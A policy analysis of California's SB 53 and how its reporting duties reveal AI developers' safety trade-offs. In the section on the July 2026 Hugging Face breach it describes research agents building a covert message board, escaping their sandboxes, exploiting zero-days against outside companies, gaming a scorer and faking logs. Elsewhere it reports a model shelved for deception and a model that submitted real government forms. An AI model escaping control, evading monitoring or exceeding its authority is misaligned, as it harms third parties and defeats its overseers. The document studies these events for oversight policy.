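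Testing hours are a poor measure of rigor. The AI Security Institute spent about 10 hours of manual work developing its own universal jailbreak, which succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited requests with up to 200 attempts at each. The two results aren't directly comparable because the setups differed, but OpenAI saw the same pattern in its own campaigns, where more skilled groups found jailbreaks in less time. A company could therefore report a large number of hours by hiring less skilled testers for longer.

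The testers also attacked different models from the one OpenAI released. The two campaigns ran in December and January on earlier models, GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, with the Safety Reasoner attached. OpenAI wrote that the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". Reusing earlier work can be sensible when little has changed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic similarly bases its view of alignment risk on a report from the previous month. That card came three weeks after Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and a company releasing models at that pace would struggle to repeat every test.

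OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications, because of "infrastructure challenges" in adapting the test to its systems. More engineering time might have solved the problem, so this is the nearest thing in the card to a test cut short by a lack of resources. The omission probably did little harm, since OpenAI gave the model its High cybersecurity rating anyway.

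The card also points to a limit on human review. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the Safety Reasoner caught 89% of the dangerous responses, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that false alarms add to its staff's workload and can delay the discovery of real attackers. It didn't say how many reviewers it had.

### What companies volunteered

SB 53 required very little of this detail.

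| Detail | Who published it | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity rating and the test results behind it | OpenAI | Yes, in summary, as far as they concern catastrophic risk |
| Identity of the outside testers | OpenAI | Probably, as part of the "extent" of their role |
| The 10 hours of government testing | OpenAI | Unclear, because the act doesn't define "extent" |
| The 3,526 hours of attacks on the Safety Reasoner | OpenAI | No |
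| The six missing benchmark tasks | OpenAI | Not expressly, though leaving them out might have made the result misleading |
| SecureBio's access dates | SecureBio | No |

A company can stop publishing a voluntary figure whenever it becomes embarrassing. If OpenAI left testing hours out of its next card, a reader couldn't tell whether it had tested less or only disclosed less. Companies that disclose more can also face more scrutiny. Critics can ask about the six missing tasks because OpenAI mentioned them, while a rival that ran half of a benchmark and reported only a summary score might attract no questions.

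Companies are sometimes more open about speed in their marketing than in their safety reports. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly". The filters would sometimes block harmless requests, and Anthropic planned to refine them after launch. Most filings do not link a decision about safeguards to speed this openly. But Anthropic saved the time it would have needed to make the filters more precise by accepting, by its own account, a less convenient product for customers with harmless requests.

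### Models that never ship

A transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which in the text that AGORA reproduces means letting an outside party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. SecureBio could therefore test GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before any report was due, and a company's own staff can use a model indefinitely without triggering one.

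The public record therefore covers only models that passed. Suppose a strict developer finishes twelve models in a year, holds back three because of bad test results and releases nine. A lax developer finishes twelve equally risky models, lowers its standards and releases them all. The strict developer publishes nine reports and the lax one publishes twelve, all for models that met their developer's standards. A reader who sees only the reports might conclude that the lax developer was more productive and no less careful.

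OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a model without a release report. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped plans to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorized tasks. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish anything about the decision.

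OpenAI did release a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, has sections on whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. But the law gives nobody outside the company a right to see the results that stopped the other model.

Press coverage of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative under the four-part test than any report discussed so far. OpenAI gave up time, and presumably revenue. The yardstick was its own alignment standard, the competing aim was an October launch, and its safety chief publicly connected the failed tests to the decision. This is a fairly clear trade-off in favor of safety. Some doubt remains because the explanation came from the company and makes it look good. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions may also be a bad product, in which case OpenAI would have made the same decision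 for commercial reasons.

Delays are nearly as hard to see when the model is eventually released. The report has to include the release date but not the date the company originally planned. A developer that postponed a launch by two months to finish its tests would file the same information as one that launched on schedule.

This gap tends to hide decisions that reflect well on developers, which they are free to publicize themselves. It also hides the opposite case, in which a company abandons a model because the safeguards it needs would cost too much. Outsiders would learn of that only if the company or an employee told them.

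### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group compared OpenAI's release report for GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's framework and alleged a breach. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model was part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI-assisted coding.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches safeguards to its risk ratings. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model was the company's first to pass the thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated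 networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was High, so the company treated it as High and wrote that this meant "activating the associated safeguards".

The dispute is about which safeguards those were. OpenAI put in place several safeguards against misuse by customers, including the Safety Reasoner and identity checks. The framework also provides for "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment", as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes them. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against the company while staff use it. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that Gallagher writes for, argued that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI didn't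 appear to have met it.

OpenAI had addressed the point in a note near the end of the card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity required these safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It promised to make this explicit in later versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

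Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't "look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that two outside analysts, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also said that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, even if it was unclear. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

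OpenAI's card contains evidence for each side. OpenAI admitted that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy. It wrote that the model's performance in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and it reported that US government testers saw the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was better than human experts at sabotaging AI research when told to, and warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rest on what a model can't do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI made in its defense. But a model can improve without crossing a threshold, and Apollo's tasks were short and took place in a sandbox. The security company Irregular ran a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of it.

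According to the card, OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring wouldn't prevent harm to the standard that a formal safeguards report on internal deployment would require. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI had come close to conceding a breach.

No public enforcement action appears to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In July, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. OpenAI now also has the separate statutory framework of 28 May, so the parties to a new case would first have to settle which document, or which parts of both, bound the company.

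### What a breach would show about resources

A finding that OpenAI broke its framework would mean that its protection fell below a level the company had set itself. Most cases lack such a standard, which leaves room to argue about how much protection was enough. Monitoring that can stop a model's actions as they happen takes computing power and engineers, so a missing safeguard also implies that the company did not spend the necessary money or time. Nolan's account of the race in coding models suggests a competing aim.

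Nothing yet links that aim to the missing safeguard, and several other explanations fit the known facts. OpenAI may have drafted the rule poorly. It wrote the rule in April 2025, before it had a model in this category, and may have meant then what it now says it meant. OpenAI's experts and the Midas Project may have had an honest technical disagreement about how autonomous the model was. Or perhaps nobody at the company compared the new rating with the old text until the card was nearly finished, which is the plain reading of "recently realized". That would be a compliance failure, and an easy one to avoid. OpenAI also may not yet have been able to build adequate real-time monitoring, however much it spent.

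A court could find a violation without deciding which of these explanations is right. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not the duty to follow a framework, so even an innocent misreading could be a breach. A penalty therefore wouldn't show why the breach happened, but internal records could. If they showed that engineers had asked for another month to finish the monitoring and an executive had refused because of the launch date, that would be a trade-off. If the first message about the clause was written after the decision to launch, carelessness would be the better explanation.

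OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution. If it had waited for firmer evidence, the disputed requirement wouldn't have applied, and the Midas Project would have had much less to compare. A developer watching the case might conclude that it is legally safest to be slower to give a model a high rating.

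## Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

A developer can let its staff use its most capable model for months before release, or never release it, without publishing a transparency report on it. SB 53 separately requires developers to send Cal OES a confidential summary of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

Safety work may be especially easy to cut during internal use. Staff want a new model early because it helps them write code and run experiments, and most safeguards slow that work down or use computing power. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They say internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, especially when evaluators are testing the limits of a model's capabilities.

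OpenAI was running such a test in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first described one of the models as "pre-release". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later reported that this model, which drove most of the attack, was "not intended for public use" and that only a few staff had used it for research. OpenAI would therefore never have had to publish a transparency report on it.

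### What the duty leaves to the developer

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing.

The act doesn't define "summary" or specify what one must contain, though it does list what Cal OES must ask for in an incident report. A developer doesn't have to name the model, date the assessment or state how many people worked on it. The act also doesn't require the developer to keep the full assessment, because the five-year retention rule applies only to material the developer redacts from published documents.

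"Any assessment" is the most important phrase for resource trade-offs. The developer must summarise the assessments it has made, but this sentence doesn't require it to make any, so a developer that cut this work would have less to report. A duty to assess can come only from the developer's own framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use. If the developer's framework commits it to assessing every model before staff use it widely, the state should receive regular summaries. If the commitment is vague, the developer may have little to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring a company to report assessments, without setting minimum requirements for them, gives it an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously.

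The act's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. If a developer studies whether an internal model might delete a colleague's files or break into one company's servers, it doesn't have to summarise the study unless the study also covers harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage.

The act doesn't define "internal use" either. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a developer could argue that training and testing are development and fall outside the duty. But the act also requires developers to cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use, which can happen in a test as easily as in daily work. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so whether internal use includes testing could determine whether the state ever receives an assessment of a similar risk.

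The developer also chooses the schedule, and it has to tell Cal OES what it chose but doesn't need the agency's approval. Even three months is a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber danger in its upcoming Astra model, and it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A developer on a quarterly schedule could discover a danger, respond to it and release the model between two summaries.

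There is still a good argument for periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena cite the view of METR and similar organisations that these reports save time and avoid an incentive to rush assessments just before a launch.

### Who may read the summaries

Cal OES quotes the duty word for word on the public page of its reporting portal and adds no guidance there on what a summary should contain.

The act requires Cal OES to let only staff with "a specific need to know" see the summaries. It also exempts them from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify such a limit on public access. The Legislature's stated reason is that disclosing the summaries, incident reports or employee reports could endanger the public or hamper the handling of an incident.

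That is a sound reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired flaw or a way to defeat monitoring, but a weaker reason to withhold the date of an assessment, the number of models it covered or the fact that a developer sent a summary. The Legislature handled the same concern differently for frameworks and transparency reports, which developers must publish but may redact.

The act also gives Cal OES less to do with a summary than with an incident report.

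| Provision in SB 53 | Internal-use summary | Critical safety incident report from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES must review it | No | Yes |
| Express power to send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies | No | Yes |
| Cal OES must cover it in a yearly anonymised report | No | Yes |
| Exempt from the Public Records Act | Yes | Yes |

Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework, yet the act doesn't expressly provide for sending summaries to the Attorney General. State lawyers may count as people with a need to know, but the act doesn't specify whether they do. Arnold and Llerena call it "confusing" that some state laws restrict the sharing of this information. They argue that assessments of internal use are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, an area where the federal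 government usually leads.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, and the final bill lets only a few officials see the summaries. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still called the summaries "particularly important", because the gravest dangers may appear long before a model is released and transparency reports cover only released models.

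Outsiders can't check whether developers submit the summaries. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. She was speaking about the law as a whole, but the doubt is greatest for the confidential filings, because anyone can look up a framework or a system card.

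### What the state could learn from a series

One summary may reveal little, but officials could compare several from the same developer. Suppose a developer's first two summaries describe a separate assessment of each new model, completed before most staff could use it. The third describes one joint assessment of four models, completed after staff had been using them for a month. Cal OES could see that the developer had done less work, or done it later, but not whether it was saving time or the four models were nearly identical. Officials could ask, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand an answer.

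A series of summaries could also cover models that the developer never released or publicly disclosed. If the developer assessed those models during internal use, its summaries should mention the results. Officials could compare each summary with what the developer published in the same quarter. For example, if a summary described gaps in monitoring, that would be hard to reconcile with a public claim that monitoring was complete.

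According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models in development had escaped control at companies that decided not to mention it. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Mission Local later reported that Meta had disclosed one too. The summaries could give Cal OES part of the answer, but only for episodes that developers had discussed in their assessments of catastrophic risk.

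### What OpenAI published voluntarily

Some developers also report on risk voluntarily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for risk reports every three to six months, close to SB 53's timetable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its internal safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

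OpenAI wrote that before the attack it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. It considered these the highest-risk activities. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. Under the new system, automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

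The account describes the resources and time these measures took, which SB 53 does not require companies to disclose. OpenAI wrote that monitoring used extra computing power, that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many Astra workloads remained on hold until they met the new standard. It was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, so other research had to wait longer.

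These details strengthen the evidence that OpenAI gave up speed for safety after the attack. The evidence from before the attack is much weaker. OpenAI had rationed its monitoring and explained the choice by the level of risk, but it didn't say whether cost had also played a part. A summary from the spring, before OpenAI had an attack to explain, might have recorded the gap in monitoring.

A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to require stronger cybersecurity throughout the development process. Such a rule could improve protection during internal use, but the public would still need a way to check that companies followed it.

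### The dispute over the "Critical" level

The attack also led to a dispute about whether OpenAI should already have stopped work on the research model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. It also commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

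OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates that a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

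Several critics told Fortune in July that the research model appeared to have passed this threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the model met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and chained together several previously unknown flaws. But he also thought the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels" if that phrase requires something as serious as control over a computer's operating system.

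That doubt affects only the first route to Critical. The second seems to give the critics a better argument, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The critics would still have to show that the company's systems were well defended and that the strategy was new.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report and a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack. It also said it had rated "previous models" as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in the attack along with the research model. "Previous models" might include the research model, but OpenAI didn't name it.

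CyberScoop's reporting on the model doesn't settle the question. OpenAI described the model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which might suggest a High rating. But OpenAI had also trained it to be more persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which would help a model carry out a long attack without human direction.

A public summary might at least have shown whether OpenAI assessed the research model's cyber capabilities before the attack, and what rating it gave. If OpenAI had rated the model High, the dispute would be about the quality of its tests and judgment. If it had rated the model Critical and carried on, critics would have strong evidence that it put something else ahead of its own rule. If it had made no assessment, the next question would be whether staff lacked the time or thought a small research project didn't need one.

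Cal OES may already have the answer, although OpenAI could have met its duty with a summary that didn't name the model. Publishing a rating doesn't seem to endanger the public in the way the Legislature feared. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, along with the steps it was taking, and revealed no method of attack.

Even a Critical rating might not have put OpenAI in breach of SB 53. The promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune describes as voluntary, and OpenAI's separate statutory framework has no equally clear rule for doing so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so anyone judging its conduct in July will need the earlier text.

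## Critical safety incident reports

A critical safety incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, whereas frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries describe what a developer plans, tests or expects. An incident report could therefore expose a safeguard that a developer left out to save time or money. But a developer has to file one only when an event fits one of four narrow definitions, and even then it has to disclose very little.

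### What a developer must report, and when

In the text that AGORA reproduces, any of these four events is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
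4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

Only the fourth type of critical safety incident can happen without anyone being harmed. If a foreign spy agency stole a model's weights, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft unless it led to an injury. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, so their laws have the same gap.

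A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, which must review developers' reports but need not review the public's.

Cal OES has to collect four facts about each incident:

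1. its date;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement of what happened;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer doesn't have to report the cause of an incident, how many staff were monitoring the model, how extensive that monitoring was, or any earlier warnings. It might include some of this in the short statement, but its report would be complete without it. The act doesn't stop Cal OES from adding questions, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to answer them. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know after an attack, including how long the developer took to detect it and whether similar incidents should have alerted it to the risk. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer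 must keep.

The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, which depends partly on how much it spends on monitoring. A developer that monitors its models poorly may discover an incident months late, or never, without missing the deadline. Fifteen days is also a short time to establish a cause. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

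### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 shows how much those four facts can leave out. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. To let the models install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, a service on its own network that fetches software packages.

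On 12 May, an agent (a copy of a model working on a task with software tools) left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began using Artifactory as a message board. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet by making Artifactory send a request on its behalf.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took Artifactory offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the message board, and resumed testing. By OpenAI's account,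 the leaders of the outage response hadn't known about the board or understood its significance, so the earlier findings apparently hadn't reached them.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

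On 9 July, one broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day, another found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. On 11 July, agents used two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) to steal more credentials from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them. They then gained full control of at least one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reported that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

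KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, after agents had turned back to its internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI later tested its current monitoring system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI explained that it had reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off filters that block hacking, but a monitor that only raises an alert wouldn't have lowered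 the models' scores. Cost doesn't appear in this explanation or in the chief scientist's, which was that OpenAI had underestimated the model.

If the duty had applied, OpenAI could have met it by reporting that, during internal use, agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers, and by stating which definition the incident fitted. It could have left out the sightings in May, the alert in June and the missing monitors, the facts most relevant to whether it had neglected safety work. The date of the incident would also have been open to argument. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, while according to OpenAI's later timeline they were running commands there on 11 July, two months after the first message in Artifactory. A deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, three weeks before OpenAI published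 its findings.

### The attack under the four definitions

The first three definitions are fairly easy to rule out. The agents reached deep into OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI doesn't describe any theft of model weights, and nobody is known to have suffered an injury. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The third definition comes closest, since OpenAI lost control of its agents, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, for several days. The incident falls outside that definition only because the agents physically hurt no one.

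The fourth requires no injury, and there are arguments on both sides of each of its elements.

| Element | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | Agents tried to trick the program that scored the test, and to tamper with logs | They escaped mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Scoring and logging are ways for a developer to check on a model | The agents' aim may only have been to pass the test |
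| It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior | ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception, and the first message board arose during training | OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had reduced their safeguards |
| This demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models attacked a real company without instructions, using flaws nobody had known about | The harm was small, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm |

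In July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, Arnold and Llerena thought the third of these elements was arguably met and the last would be the hardest to satisfy. The August investigation strengthened the case on deception. Mission Local, citing METR, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. The last element requires an increase in risk, but the act doesn't specify what to measure it against. Anyone who believes the research model had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity would probably find the element satisfied, but that level is OpenAI's own standard and the act doesn't refer to it. A reasonable official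 could decide either way.

California decided that the attack wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have known about the attempts to tamper with logs. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain which part of the fourth definition the attack failed to meet.

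GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the European Union, and a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement. Although the attack fell below the threshold, California sued OpenAI over it in November, as Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

### Is the threshold too high?

Senator Wiener appears to have become more critical of the law over the summer. In July, he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, although his work on AI wasn't finished. By September, he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack because the bill could be triggered in several ways. He mainly criticized those who had dismissed SB 1047's concerns as science fiction. Wiener was then running for Congress and had an interest in showing that his first bill had been right,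 but the state's position supports his complaint about the threshold. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold, because Cal OES has to review every developer's report and a long list of minor failures could bury a serious one. Some incidents that companies have disclosed voluntarily would add to that list. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was meant to fill out a practice copy of a government form but found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. The episode is informative about how the model behaves when a test breaks down, but it was far from catastrophic.

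A lower threshold would also be harder to define. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty, so it needs to know which incidents it must report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework that also uses the term "critical safety incident", pointed to a cyber-incident reporting law that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the law still had no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

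These objections would be stronger if the reports were burdensome. Arnold and Llerena argue that a high bar maklittle sense when reporting imposes little burden, and that a law limited to mass casualties and enormous losses would give the government only information it already had. They also see a circular problem in the fourth definition, because often nobody can establish whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk to the public has risen, without the information that a report is supposed to provide. Sorting reports after they arrive is a better way to address Cal OES's worry about volume, and Ziosi and co-authors list how to do that among the choices California has yet to make.

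### The first annual report

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing.

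The act doesn't list what the report should contain. Cal OES could give the number of incidents of each kind and the share that involved internal use, since developers have to supply both. But the first report may contain very little. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. If Cal OES keeps its position, the report could omit the Hugging Face attack. And if Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, it may have to remove more detail, because even a brief description might identify the company.

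A larger number of incidents wouldn't be much evidence about any developer's choices either. The total covers all developers and comes without the information needed to interpret it, such as how many models the developers ran, for how long and with what monitoring. It also depends on how many incidents they noticed.

Suppose one developer has ten reportable incidents in a year and detects eight, while another has twenty and detects four. The state receives twelve reports, two-thirds of them from the developer with fewer incidents. The next year, the first developer halves its monitoring budget and detects only four of its ten incidents, so the state's total falls to eight. Legislators might conclude from the drop that AI development has become safer, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed and one company has cut its safety work.

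The events of 2026 show how much incident reports depend on detection. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. When OpenAI reviewed old training records with better monitors, it also found rare cases of agents collaborating through channels they weren't supposed to use. A rise in reports after a company improves its monitoring could therefore be a good sign.

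The count could also fall because developers start reporting under federal rules instead. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply with SB 53's incident-reporting rules by following the federal ones, which don't have to require a report to California. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defense official in charge of designing a process for this. If Cal OES designates the resulting rules, some incidents may never reach its annual count.

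### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when no harm results, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. To limit the burden, they would let a developer dealing with an emergency file a simple notice first and a fuller report later. They would also let agencies investigate and decide what reports must contain, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident.

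In GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, Zaheed Kara goes further, proposing that developers report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that serious cases lead to independent investigations. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix what went wrong. Kara also suggests piloting a safe harbor, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. The safe harbor might help with the incentive problem in the earlier example, where the company that monitors more closely has more to report.

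Lowering the threshold alone would produce more reports with the same four facts. Rules on investigation and evidence would do more to reveal trade-offs. If such rules had applied in July, an investigator could have asked who decided to leave the evaluations unmonitored, and whether anyone had proposed monitoring them and faced objections over cost.

State officials have recommended expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November. Newsom leaves office in January, but according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

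OpenAI had made its own proposal on 21 August, asking for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Calls For California To Strengthen Its AI Safety Laws*). According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), developers would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. They would also have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

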